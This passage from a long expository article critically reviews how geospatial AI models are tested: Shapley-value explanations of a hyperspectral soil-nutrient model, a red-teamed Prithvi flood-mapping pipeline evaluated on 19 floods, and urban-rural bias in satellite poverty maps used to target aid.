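where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The value v(S) is typically the model's average prediction when it has only the features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. Nobody could list every set of 1,200 features, but efficient programs exist for models made of decision trees.

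Because credits can be added together, Zaigrajew and colleagues could combine them into groups that are meaningful to a soil scientist. They summed the credits of all features from the same wavelength and, separately, of all features from the same mathematical transformation. They then drew a chart with wavelengths on one axis and transformations on the other. The gradient features, which measure how the spectrum rises and falls, had the most influence. The important wavelengths were scattered across the spectrum.

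EAGLEEYES uses both gradients and Fourier transforms. Wavelength labels suit gradients better, because a gradient belongs to a narrow part of the spectrum, while a Fourier transform mixes all the bands.

Correlation between neighbouring bands is a more general problem. The bands are only about 3 nanometres apart, so neighbours record nearly the same light. If A and B carried identical information, each might add 6 alone, but the pair would also add only 6, so each would get a credit of 3. With ten identical bands, each would get 0.6, and an unrelated band that adds 1 would rank above all of them. A forest might also use just one of the ten, which would get all the credit and make the other nine look useless. Adding up credits over a wider range of wavelengths corrects for this, provided the tester knows which bands belong together.

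### What the explanations revealed

The team found the model's clearest failure before calculating any Shapley values, when they plotted its predictions against the laboratory values. The plot showed that 90% of the predictions fell within a narrow range, so the model made large errors on fields with unusually high or low values.

The Shapley values suggested a reason, as they showed that the models relied on less than 1% of their features. For phosphorus, the Shapley value of the most influential feature peaked when the feature reached 2 and then levelled off. A less influential feature seemed to matter mainly for a few unusual fields. The team concluded that the model made a simple estimate from a few features and had memorised some outliers from its training data.

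But the explanations did not show why particular predictions failed. In an appendix, the team compared the worst overestimates, the worst underestimates and the best predictions. The same features appeared in all three groups, though their order of importance differed, and the individual cases suggested no general rule.

Nalepa and colleagues found another pattern without using an explanation method. They grouped EAGLEEYES's errors by farmer and saw clearly different distributions. The farmers may have treated their land differently or taken soil samples in slightly different ways, so the fault could lie in the model or in the reference data.

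### Three features compared with none

To test whether the model depended on so few features, Zaigrajew and colleagues trained new models on only the most important ones. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the prediction and the laboratory value. The figures for 1,200 and three features are theirs, and the others are the official competition results from Nalepa and colleagues.

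| Soil property | 1,200 features | 3 features | Official EAGLEEYES result | Always guessing the training average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 22.6 | 23.3 | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Potassium | 48.4 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| Magnesium | 31.3 | 32.6 | 25.9 | 30.5 |
| pH | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.174 | 0.201 |

Removing 1,197 features increased the error by 1% to 4%. Zaigrajew and colleagues say this confirms that the models depend on a few features. The smaller models would also suit a satellite, which has little computing power.

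They do not report the error from always guessing the average. On these figures, both of their models did worse than that, and removing the last three features as well would have reduced the error for every property. If so, the experiment compared two models that had learned almost nothing useful, and their similar scores are weak evidence of which features matter.

That conclusion depends on both sets of figures coming from the same test data, which Zaigrajew and colleagues do not say explicitly. They describe the same 1,154 test patches, and four of the seven authors also worked on the competition paper, so the team could have had access to the unpublished test values. Even a different split of the data would probably give a similar baseline, since the organisers matched the range of soil values in the training and test sets. The two results for EAGLEEYES may differ because Zaigrajew and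 colleagues tested a weaker version of the winning model. The winning entry combined random forests with nearest neighbours, while they describe only random forests.

The team also supported its claim with a t-test, which found no significant difference between the full and reduced models. That does not prove they are equally good, because a test can miss a real difference. Suppose the t-test compared the absolute errors for phosphorus on 1,154 patches. The official results imply that these errors have a standard deviation of about 21, so the standard error of the difference would be

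21 × √(2 / 1,154) = 0.87.

The measured difference of 0.7 would then have a 95% interval from about −1.0 to 2.4, so the reduced model could be slightly better or more than 10% worse. A stronger test would set an acceptable loss in advance, say 5%, and check that the whole interval lies below it. Comparing the two models' errors field by field would narrow the interval, since some fields are hard for both.

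The team's own results suggest that the loss of accuracy is small but real. Across four versions of the model and four soil properties, the reduced model had a larger error in 15 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other. The comparisons use the same fields, so they are not independent, but chance alone would rarely produce such a one-sided result.

Retraining also tests a new model rather than EAGLEEYES. The new model may do well with three features even if EAGLEEYES used many others that carry the same information. To find out what EAGLEEYES depends on, a tester would keep it unchanged, scramble the other 1,197 features and measure how much its predictions got worse.

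### A poor model or little information in the data

A model that uses few features and makes cautious predictions may be too simple, and a better model would then help. It may also be doing about as well as any model could with images that reveal little about the soil, and improving the predictions would then require better data.

The narrow range of predictions is not conclusive, because even a good model's predictions should stay close to the average when its inputs provide little information. If a well-calibrated model accounts for a share R² of the variation, the standard deviation of its predictions is √R² times that of the true values. For phosphorus, the official R² is 0.15 and the true values have a standard deviation of about 31, so the predictions should have a standard deviation of about 12.

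Outliers would suffer as well. The average field has a phosphorus value of about 70. If the relationship is roughly linear, the same model would on average give a field with a true value of 200 an estimate of only about

70 + 0.15 × (200 − 70) = 90.

Predictions much narrower than the formula allows would point to a poor model. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not make this comparison.

Some of the evidence suggests that the images contain little information about the soil. Nalepa and colleagues note that magnesium may have no well-defined signature between 400 and 900 nanometres. The third-placed team found almost no correlation between any soil property and any individual band, although the runners-up found some, highest for magnesium. The top five entries used quite different methods, including a neural network, and none accounted for more than 27% of the variation in any property.

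Two newer models did slightly worse than EAGLEEYES on the same soil data. Leonardi, Brovelli and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Gaps and Spatial Priors*, adapted TerraMind, a geospatial foundation model, to the data and compared it with published results for another model, SpectralEarth. SpectralEarth, trained on hyperspectral images, received the full spectrum and scored 0.810 on the competition's scale. TerraMind, trained on satellite images with far fewer bands, received only 12 bands and scored 0.813. The gap was much wider on telling tree species apart, a task where the spectrum matters more, with an average IoU of 0.657 for TerraMind and 0.766 for SpectralEarth. The models differ in more than the number of bands, so these gaps do not measure exactly how much the extra bands help.

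TerraMind's 12 bands are also a useful comparison for the three-feature experiment. Leonardi and colleagues chose the bands to match those of an existing satellite, without using an explanation method. If bands chosen that way do almost as well as the full spectrum, the success of a few features chosen with Shapley values is weak evidence that the method found the right features.

Leonardi and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the task or errors in the laboratory values may limit every model. They also suggest nutrients may be detectable indirectly, through organic matter and clay. But the clay signal they describe lies near 2,200 nanometres, far outside the range of the competition's images.

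The most direct way to measure the limit would be to sample some fields twice and send both mixtures to the laboratory. If the two values for a field often differed by 15 or 20, no model would be likely to predict phosphorus much more closely than EAGLEEYES did. If they nearly always agreed, errors in sampling and analysis would no longer be a good explanation for the model's errors, although changes in the soil before the flight still might be.

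### Intuition-1 in orbit

Intuition-1 launched in November 2023 and was already in orbit when the red-teaming paper appeared. The European Space Agency (ESA), which supported the project, expected tests of the satellite's camera and AI to begin in spring 2024. According to ESA's project page, *KP Labs Sp. z o.o. (PL)*, the satellite was to discard cloudy images, find areas of bare soil and only then estimate the soil's properties. Seed Daily lists cloud detection, urban analysis and vegetation mapping among the tasks the satellite carried out in its first year, but not soil estimation, so it is unclear whether a descendant of EAGLEEYES has done its intended job in space.

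Zaigrajew and colleagues had also tested versions with 192 bands to match the satellite's camera, and got similar results. But those images showed the same fields from the same flight on a cloudless day, so the tests could not show how well the model would work on images taken from orbit, through the whole atmosphere, or on soils in other countries. This is a possible distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Explaining the model's predictions on the old data would not reveal it.

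Hugging Face hosts models based on the winning code on its *HYPERVIEW RandomForest* page, and the training data are public. So anyone could set aside some of the training fields, retrain the models on the rest and report the missing baseline.

### Later tests of explanations

Haidar and Oramas (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Hyperspectral Imaging*, checked explanations more directly. They trained two neural networks to recognise land cover in two well-known hyperspectral images, one of the university area in Pavia, Italy, and one of farmland at Salinas. Three explanation methods, including an approximation of Shapley values, ranked the bands by importance. The researchers then replaced the bands with their average values, a fifth at a time, starting with the most important. If a ranking is good, the unchanged network should lose confidence quickly, so they measured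 how fast its confidence fell.

The researchers also retrained each network on the 30 most influential bands. One network kept nearly all its accuracy. The other lost between 1.4 and 2.6 percentage points, which does not fit the paper's summary that 30 bands "match or exceed" the full spectrum. The researchers did not compare their choice with 30 evenly spaced bands, so some of the success may reflect how similar neighbouring bands are. The small images they cut from each scene also overlapped, so some test pixels may have appeared in the training data.

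The three methods picked overlapping parts of the spectrum, which Haidar and Oramas regard as a sign of reliability. For the Pavia data, this agreement means little because the reported bands span 0.43 to 0.84 micrometres, nearly the sensor's whole range of 0.43 to 0.86. Within that range, the methods' choices often peaked at different wavelengths. For one network, they peaked at 0.55 micrometres (green light) with one method and at 0.73 (the edge of the infrared) with the Shapley approximation.

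In 2025 the competition's organisers included this kind of testing in a new contest, ESA Φ-lab's *HYPERVIEW 2*, which asked teams to estimate six other elements in soil, including copper and zinc, from satellite images. Teams then had to use explanation methods to "red-team" their own model and up to five of the best models. They presented the results in October at a workshop during an AI conference in Bologna (PUT Vision, *EASi Workshop at ECAI-2025*, 2025). The final ranking averaged each team's ranks for prediction and explanation.

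The organisers judged the explanations with a questionnaire. Its sample questions covered whether the methods were reproducible, unbiased, correctly interpreted and new, but not whether an explanation had helped the team find a failure and confirm it on other fields. By those criteria, a team could do well with an elegant analysis that found nothing wrong with the model, and would lose points for novelty if it simply split the errors by farmer, as Nalepa and colleagues had done.

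## A flood-mapping model tested on 19 floods

The soil model's testers used images that others had already cleaned and cut into fields, but a flood map for an emergency service has to start from ordinary satellite images. Programs must find the images, remove the clouds, line everything up and pass it to the model in the right form, and a mistake at any step can ruin the map. In *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested this whole pipeline around the geospatial foundation model Prithvi-EO-2.0. They believe theirs is the first red teaming of such a model in operational use.

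The team red teamed the pipeline without an attacker, by running it on one flood after another and deliberately varying the region, satellite, atmospheric conditions and land cover. For each kind of failure, they recorded the cause, symptoms, severity and a fix. After every fix, they reran the pipeline on the earlier floods to check that the fix had not broken anything.

### From satellite images to a flood map

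NASA and IBM developed Prithvi-EO-2.0 with several universities. They trained it on 4.2 million samples, each showing one place on four dates, from an archive of Landsat and Sentinel-2 images (Szwarcman, Roy et al., *Prithvi-EO-2.0*, 2024). The model learned to fill in hidden parts of the images, which required no labels. The team then adapted it to floods with Sen1Floods11, a set of 446 images from 11 floods in which people had marked the water. The best version reached an IoU of 0.83 for water on the test images.

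Kolluru and colleagues used the public flood-mapping version without further training. Their pipeline has seven steps:

1. A program downloads images with six spectral bands: blue, green, red, near infrared and two in the shortwave infrared. Each pixel covers 30 metres of ground.
2. It discards pixels under cloud or cloud shadow, converts the images to one coordinate system and joins them.
3. It rescales each band, using the average and standard deviation of the images in Prithvi's original training data.
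4. It cuts the result into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, about 15 kilometres across.
5. Prithvi estimates the probability of water in each pixel, and the program marks pixels above 0.5 as flooded.
6. Four corrections remove likely errors on shaded slopes, under haze or smoke and on dense green vegetation, along with permanent lakes and rivers.
7. The program compares the finished map with a reference map.

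The online version took 30 seconds per flood on average. The images usually become available two or three days after the satellite passes, so computing time adds little to the delay in producing a map.

The corrections removed 277 of the 10,579 square kilometres that the model had marked, or 2.6%, but the map of the 2023 flood around Ravenna, in Italy, lost 19%. Kolluru and colleagues attribute this to shadows in the Apennine foothills, but their own rule makes this unlikely. It removes a pixel only if the sun's rays arrive more than 85 degrees from the perpendicular to the ground. The mid-morning sun over Ravenna in late May is about 30 degrees from overhead, so only slopes steeper than about 55 degrees could qualify. One of the other corrections probably removed most of that area. The team reports how much area the corrections removed, but not whether they made the maps more accurate.

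### Scores on unfamiliar floods

The 19 floods occurred between 2017 and 2025 on six continents, and none was in Sen1Floods11. The Libya test covered one tile and the southern Brazil test covered 90. The model showed no visible advantage on the six floods in countries that Sen1Floods11 includes, such as India and Nigeria. Its average F1 was 0.54 on those six and 0.64 on the other 13.

The team used two existing products as reference data. Copernicus Global Flood Monitoring, a European service, covers all 19 floods. It uses radar, which works through cloud, and marks water only where the ground is normally dry. OPERA's surface-water product covers 12 of the floods. It uses the same kind of optical images as Prithvi and marks all visible water, including permanent lakes and rivers.

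| Average score | Radar flood map, 19 floods | Surface-water map, 12 floods |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| IoU | 0.46 | 0.49 |

IoU with the radar map ranged from 0.13 in Myanmar to 0.79 in Libya. Simple accuracy would not have shown this variation, since even the Myanmar map was 93% accurate.

IoU against the radar map varied widely by land cover. It was 52% on cropland, 45% on wetland and 41% on grassland, but only 4% both under trees and in built-up areas.

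The paper's title also mentions flood type, but the evidence that type matters is much weaker. Average F1 was 0.69 for river floods, 0.61 for dam failures, 0.56 for tropical cyclones and 0.55 for flash floods. But floods of the same type often had very different scores, and two of the four best scores were for a cyclone in Mozambique and a flash flood in China. By the published figures, type accounts for only 11% of the variation, less than the 17% that sorting the 19 floods at random into four groups of the same sizes would account for on average.

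### Why the two reference maps show opposite errors

The model marks far too much water compared with the radar map, but misses a lot of the water in the surface-water map. A single flood map can produce both results if the references define water differently.

Suppose the model marks 100 square kilometres, of which 50 are flood water, 25 are other standing water and 25 are dry. One reference shows only flood water, 55 square kilometres of it, including the 50 that the model marked. The other shows all water, 125 square kilometres of it, including the 75 that the model marked.

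| Reference | Correctly marked | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood water only | 50 | 50 / 100 = 0.50 | 50 / 55 = 0.91 | 50 / 105 = 0.48 |
| All water | 75 | 75 / 100 = 0.75 | 75 / 125 = 0.60 | 75 / 150 = 0.50 |

These invented figures are close to the measured averages. The contrast also remains on the 12 floods with both maps, where average precision and recall were 0.43 and 0.88 against the radar map, and 0.75 and 0.60 against the surface-water map. In the Nigerian flood, an extreme case, only 23% of the area the model marked was flooded on the radar map, but 98% was water on the surface-water map.

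Different definitions probably don't explain all of this. If they did, the water missing from the model's maps would mostly be permanent lakes and rivers, which the pipeline removes on purpose. In Brazil, the published scores imply that the surface-water map showed about 950 square kilometres of water that the model's map lacked, yet all four corrections together removed only 76. The published area "before correction" may already have excluded some permanent water. If it didn't, the model missed a lot of water that another method found.

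The missing water is unlikely to be mostly permanent. In *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods*, Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) tested smaller versions of Prithvi on the Sen1Floods11 images. All the neural networks they compared found at least 98% of the permanent water, but only 80% to 85% of the other water.

The sensors may also give different results for the same ground. In Nigeria, many of the pixels where the two maps differed were on cropland and wetland, and Kolluru and colleagues suggest that Prithvi marked soaked soil as flooded where the radar product did not. Converting the radar map to 30-metre pixels also adds some error, because each takes its label from just one of about nine 10-metre radar pixels.

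Neither reference is ground truth, as the team acknowledges, and neither is fully independent of the map it scores. Prithvi and the surface-water product could both misclassify a dark surface in an optical image as water, and the test would then count the error as a success. The radar service also supplies the mask that the pipeline uses to remove permanent water, so its map and the pipeline's are more likely to agree about lakes and rivers.

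The choice of reference also matters in flood forecasting. Kolluru and colleagues cite work that re-evaluated Google's forecasting system using observed river levels, instead of modelled ones, to define floods. The median F1 for floods of a size expected every five years fell from about 0.42 to below 0.20.

### How a pipeline can spoil a good map

The team identified 23 kinds of failure in four stages. The share for corrections in the table is the total minus the three published shares.

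| Stage | Kinds of failure | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Getting and preparing the images | 8 | 42% |
| Running the model and reassembling the map | 6 | 23% |
| Corrections | 5 | 23% |
| Comparison with the reference | 4 | 12% |

Mismatched coordinates can make a program compare different places. This happens when, for example, one map gives positions in metres from a local origin, another gives them in degrees of latitude and longitude, and the program overlays them without converting properly. Suppose the model perfectly outlines a north-south strip of flood water 300 metres wide, but the map is placed 150 metres too far east. Half the strip still overlaps the reference, and the IoU falls from 1 to 0.33. A shift of 300 metres would reduce it to zero.

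Similar errors can arise when the program puts the tiles back together. If it works out each tile's position from the previous one and is half a pixel off each time, the error after 20 tiles is ten pixels, or 300 metres. The team solved this by giving every tile a fixed position on a grid.

Rescaling a scene by its own average and standard deviation can hide the water when much of the scene is flooded. Suppose water reflects 5% of near-infrared light and land reflects 25%, and the training images average 25% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Water is then two standard deviations below average, and the model learns to recognise it at that value. If the program instead uses the values of a scene that is 70% water, the average falls to 11% and the standard deviation to about 9 points, so the same water is only 0.65 standard deviations below average. The team found that this rescaling made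 the results worse. In Mozambique, the model marked 71% of the usable area as flooded.

Missing data cause errors when files from different satellites use different codes for an empty pixel. A program that mistakes the code for a measurement gives the model a meaningless number. If the code is zero, the gap looks black, much as open water does in the infrared. Kolluru and colleagues report that these gaps also interacted with the shadow correction, causing further errors.

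The 42% is a share of interruptions, so it leaves out failures that damaged the map without stopping the pipeline. A crash is obvious, but a map that is 300 metres out of place may reach an emergency team. Comparison with the reference caused only 12% of interruptions but took the most work to fix.

Other evidence also suggests that preparing data is a major obstacle. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11 researchers at a conservation centre. Four named the effort of preparing their own data as a barrier to customising an AI model, and one named computing cost. A review, *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026), likewise notes that flood mapping in practice depends on the supply of images and the whole processing chain as well as on the model.

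### What the repairs in Brazil changed

Kolluru and colleagues go further and conclude that most of the early error came from the pipeline rather than the model. Their evidence comes from the 2024 flood around Porto Alegre, Brazil, where the first flood map had a precision of 4.9% and a recall of 4.6% when compared with the surface-water map. After the repairs, precision was 82% and recall was 72%.

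The first scores were too low for a weak model to be the only problem. A map unrelated to the reference would have a precision equal to the share of the scene that the reference marks as water. That share was about 17% in the final test, so a precision of 4.9% would be worse than chance. The first reference may have covered another date and shown less water, but that would also be a fault in the comparison.

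According to the paper, the first scores were low because the maps did not line up, showed different dates, and used different definitions of water. A misplaced flood map would also mislead its users, but the differences in date and definition are faults in the test, and fixing them raises the score without improving the map. The four corrections can't account for much of the improvement either, since they changed the mapped area in Brazil by only 2.5%.

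The Brazilian example shows that errors in alignment and scoring can make a working model look useless. It's unclear how much of the early error came from the pipeline in general, because the team doesn't report the score after each repair or first scores for the other 18 floods. It's also unclear how good the Brazilian map is, because its precision against the radar map was still only 36% after the repairs.

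### Why 0.46 is hard to compare with 0.83

Prithvi's average IoU of 0.46 is far below the 0.83 it reached on Sen1Floods11. Kolluru and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater variety of floods in their test, but other things changed too.

The 0.83 score comes from test images of the same floods as the training images. These test images had pixels of about 10 metres and no atmospheric correction, while the pipeline uses corrected images with 30-metre pixels. People marked the water on the test images by hand and included permanent water. The radar map came from another sensor and excluded permanent water.

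Farajpoor and Narimani's results suggest how much of the drop might come from new places alone. They retrained a small version of Prithvi with one flood left out at a time. On the same test images, its IoU fell only from 0.834 to 0.830. Over all the images from each omitted flood, it averaged 0.768, with a low of 0.573 in Paraguay. Unfamiliar floods can therefore be difficult, but on this evidence they would not usually lower the score to 0.46. The comparison is limited because the model was much smaller and they had chosen some training settings using images from the omitted floods.

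A more direct test would be to run the pipeline on 30-metre images of the Sen1Floods11 test sites and score the results against the original hand-drawn labels. If the score stayed near 0.83, the drop would have to come from the new floods and references rather than the change of images.

Benchmark scores for these models are an uncertain baseline. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, found 252 cases in which at least two papers gave results for the same model, benchmark and type of test. In 47 of these cases, the results differed by five points or more. They also warn that scores on small images may not predict how accurate a whole map will be. *Leveraging AI multimodal geospatial foundation models for improved near-real-time flood mapping* (2025) recommends testing a flood model in more depth on floods, rather than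 also testing it on unrelated tasks such as finding field boundaries.

### Limits of the sensor and faults of the model

Kolluru and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining failures come from using optical images with 30-metre pixels, and would affect any model. Some clearly do, because clouds block an optical sensor's view and leaves hide the water beneath them. A flooded street 10 metres wide fills at most a third of a pixel's width, and the rest may be roofs and shadows. A flash flood may also drain before the next satellite passes.

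Cloud limits how much of a flood the model can map, and the scores do not account for this. In the Philippines, cloud covered 47% of the scene, and after all exclusions only about 680 of its 1,647 square kilometres remained. The map's recall of 0.99 can only apply to the part the satellite could see. *Assessing the value of Geo-Foundational Models for Flood Inundation Mapping* (2025) also identifies cloud and cloud shadow as major sources of error, especially during a flood.

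Giving the same images to another method can separate a sensor's limits from a model's faults. If the other method finds the water, the images contained enough information. Farajpoor and Narimani compared their small Prithvi with U-Net, an older kind of network, and with simple rules based on how strongly water reflects two bands. U-Net did slightly better on the standard test, with an IoU of 0.856 against Prithvi's 0.833. For the omitted flood in Paraguay, the simple rules reached 0.61, compared with 0.57 for Prithvi and 0.52 for U-Net, so at least some of the networks' errors there were avoidable.

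Kolluru and colleagues tested only one model, but their surface-water reference allows a rough comparison because it comes from the same kind of images. On average, the model's maps missed 40% of the water in the reference. Either the reference was wrong in those places, or the images showed water that Prithvi missed or the pipeline dropped.

The 4% IoU under trees and in built-up areas has several possible causes. The canopy hides the water, and even if the model found a flooded forest, the vegetation correction would delete it because the treetops look green. Few of the floods Prithvi was trained on were in cities. The radar reference may also be poor in these places, since the paper notes that radar-based models fail under trees and among buildings too. Oddly, the team still recommends the same radar service for floods there. The 4% is good evidence that the two maps disagree, but it doesn't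 measure how much flood water Prithvi finds.

The paper's explanation for the model's low F1 of 0.50 in Valencia, Spain, is that water is hard to map in cities, which is also doubtful. The model's recall against the radar reference map was 0.97, so it missed very little of that flood. F1 was low because the model marked almost three times as much water as the radar map did. Against the surface-water map, F1 was 0.80.

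The authors accept that training played some part. Sen1Floods11 consists mainly of river floods on open land, with few or no examples of flash floods in mountains or cyclone floods under heavy cloud. They expect a wider variety of labelled floods to help more than further training on unlabelled images.

### Whether the model is ready to use

Kolluru and colleagues call a map operationally useful if its F1 is above 0.7 and say that 10 of the 19 maps passed. Their results against the radar map don't support this, because the median F1 was 0.60 and would have been above 0.7 if 10 maps had passed. Elsewhere they count seven floods at or above 0.7. The total reaches ten only if it includes Brazil, Spain and Nigeria, which passed against the surface-water map but not the radar map. If the team counted this way, the 12 floods with two reference maps had two chances to pass.

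The team also recommends using the model "with confidence" for river floods and dam failures on open land in dry and temperate regions, where they say its F1 "consistently" exceeds 0.7. But only four of the nine river and dam floods passed against the radar map. In California's Sacramento Valley, where a river flooded land the paper describes as mainly cropland, the model's F1 was 0.60 against one reference and 0.55 against the other.

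Three of the testers, Kolluru, Maskey and Ramachandran, also helped create Prithvi-EO-2.0. Their knowledge of the system probably helped them find faults that outsiders would have missed, and they published unflattering scores. But they also had to judge which failures came from the satellite and which came from their own model.

The 19 floods were new to the model, but the team developed the pipeline on them and reran earlier floods after each fix, so the final scores may be better than a user would get on the next flood. An outside team could check this by choosing new floods, mapping them without changing the pipeline, and comparing the maps with aerial photographs or measurements on the ground.

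An emergency team usually has no reliable reference to check a new map against, so it needs another sign that the map may be wrong. Kolluru and colleagues propose counting the separate patches of flood per square kilometre of mapped water, which came to 1.3 for Libya and 30 for Myanmar. They report that maps with fewer than five patches per square kilometre consistently had an F1 above 0.7, while none with more than 15 exceeded 0.5. They found these cutoffs on the same 19 floods, so the rule still needs testing on others.

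The model's probabilities can help locate errors within a map. In Farajpoor and Narimani's test, the small Prithvi gave 5.5% of pixels a probability of water between about 0.11 and 0.89. Those uncertain pixels contained 71% of its errors, so a person could find most of the mistakes by checking a small part of the map. The other 29% were in pixels with probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which this check would miss.

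## Satellite poverty maps and errors that differ by place

Researchers train models to estimate wealth from satellite images of buildings, roads, fields and lights at night, and governments and aid agencies can use the resulting maps to choose who receives money. A map with nothing offensive in it can still do harm if it makes a poor village look better off than it is and the people there get nothing. An outside team can't check these wealth estimates against photographs, as it could with a flood map, because a photograph doesn't show how much money a household has.

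During the pandemic, Togo's Novissi programme used satellite images to find poorer districts and mobile phone records to estimate the wealth of subscribers. According to Devpolicy Blog's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026), the rural part of the programme identified 47% of poor people, compared with 33% for choosing recipients by area, but still missed more than half. Recipients needed a phone and a SIM card, and 15% of people lived in households without a phone.

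### From a household survey to a map

In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) tested maps of ten countries for differences between urban and rural areas. For seven of the countries, they used Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover 20,000 to 60,000 households each. They averaged an index of household assets over each survey cluster, which is roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. They used a similar index for Mexico, estimated consumption for India, and household income for the United States.

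A program called MOSAIKS turned satellite images of each place into 4,000 numbers, using random filters that nobody had trained to look for wealth. The team then fitted a ridge regression, which finds the weights w that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ · w)² + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the surveyed wealth of place i and xᵢ is its list of image numbers. The second term keeps the weights small so that the model is less likely to fit chance patterns. In each country, the team trained the model on a random 75% of places, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 different splits.

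### Accuracy within town and country

The maps explained 47% to 70% of the variation in wealth. To see what this would mean for aid, the team simulated a programme that pays the fifth of places that are poorest on the map. The table gives the range across the ten countries. As before, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order, and 0 means no better than chance.

| Places compared | Rank correlation | Share of the poorest fifth that the map found |
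|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.71–0.83 | 54–71% |
| Urban areas only | 0.51–0.74 | 46–65% |
| Rural areas only | 0.40–0.82 | 38–73% |

Choosing places at random would find 20%. The maps ranked rural areas less accurately than urban ones in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and urban areas less accurately in the other seven countries. The survey *Poverty Mapping* (2026) also notes that models built on predefined features have trouble with differences within cities.

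A model can have a lower correlation within a group without making larger errors there. If villages differ little in wealth, errors of the same size change their ranking more. The lower correlation still matters for a programme that serves only villages, because it depends on that ranking.

Much of the national accuracy may come from distinguishing urban from rural areas. Aiken and colleagues trained another model to predict only whether a place was urban, then used its output to rank places by wealth. In Honduras, this ranking had a rank correlation with wealth of 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the model trained on wealth. In India, the figures were 0.26 and 0.74, so the wealth model there must have used much more than urbanisation.

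### An invented country with 60 villages and 40 towns

Suppose that every town is richer than every village and a programme can pay the 20 poorest places. The model ranks every town as richer than every village, but its order within each group is hardly better than chance, with a rank correlation of 0.1.

The true ranks, from 1 to 100, have a variance of 833. The average village has a rank of 30.5 and the average town 80.5, and this gap accounts for 0.6 × 0.4 × 50² = 600 of the variance, or 72%. The overall rank correlation is therefore about

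0.72 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.75,

which is as good as in some of the ten real countries. But the programme would typically reach only seven or eight of the 20 poorest villages, when drawing 20 villages from a hat would reach 6.7 on average. The other 12 or 13 of the poorest would get nothing. They might have the same roofs and roads as their neighbours but far fewer possessions inside the houses.

All the money would correctly go to villages, so an audit of urban and rural shares would show no error. If five of the 20 poorest places were urban neighbourhoods instead, the model would miss all five. The real maps rank rural places better than this hypothetical one does, with a rank correlation of at least 0.40 within rural areas.

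### Which places lose aid

The real maps generally overestimated rural wealth and underestimated urban wealth. Like the soil model, a wealth model with limited information predicts values close to the average, which is too high for poor places. *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping* (Ru, Tennant and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in East Africa, where models overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places that depend on a single industry.

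Aid depends on how places rank, though, and the direction of the ranking errors differed by country. On average, the maps ranked rural areas as too rich in Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico and Peru, and as too poor in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States. The next table shows the share of places chosen for aid that would be rural if the programme used the survey, and the share if it used the map.

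| Country | Survey | Map | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| India | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |

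Rural Nigeria lost aid even though the map, on average, ranked its rural areas as poorer than they were, because aid depends only on the order near the bottom of the ranking.

To check whether any imprecise measure would have the same effect, the team added random errors to the true wealth figures. In the Philippines and the United States, the random errors moved aid away from rural areas, whereas the map had moved it towards them. The team argues that the model treats built-up land as a sign of wealth and so misses the urban poor. If so, the rural share should rise most in the runs where predicted wealth follows predicted urbanisation most closely. The correlation between the two was 0.47 for the United States but only 0.19 for the Philippines, so the evidence is moderate at best.

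The shifts between town and country are small compared with the total error. Of every 100 places selected nationally using the maps, 29 to 46 were not in the poorest fifth, while the number of rural places changed by at most five. In most of these countries, the typical mistake was paying one rural place instead of another.

### Why this bias is harder to find

An audit of generated portraits can compare groups of people, but an audit of a poverty map compares places, and their boundaries can be drawn in many ways. *GeoBS* (2025) points out that most fairness measures were designed for categories such as ethnicity or age, while location is continuous. Even the meaning of "rural" varies by country, since Mexico uses it for municipalities where most people live in communities of under 2,500, while the US definition can include areas whose largest town has nearly 20,000 people.

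Errors may differ more between groups of areas that nobody thought to compare. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, used satellite data and phone records to estimate deprivation in 13,985 small areas of Sri Lanka. Prediction errors were 10.8% larger in the third of areas that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. The first group includes poor areas surrounded by rich ones and rich areas surrounded by poor ones. But testers need to know an area's true wealth to put it in that group, so they can't use this check to warn users about a new map.

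Testers can't see wealth in an image, so they rely on reference data, which are only a proxy for poverty. Algama and colleagues used an index of assets from the 2012 census. The index identified 17 of the 25 larger divisions that ranked poorest in official estimates of consumption. All 1,925 areas that the team labelled as poor for training were rural, so testers can't use these labels to check whether a model finds the urban poor.

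Surveys may be scarcest where need is greatest. *AI mapping sharpens global view of human development gaps* (Oxford, 2026) reports that only about half of the poorest nations have held a census in the past decade. To protect privacy, survey organisers also randomly shift each cluster's published position by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 in the countryside, so a satellite image of a rural cluster may be centred on the wrong place.

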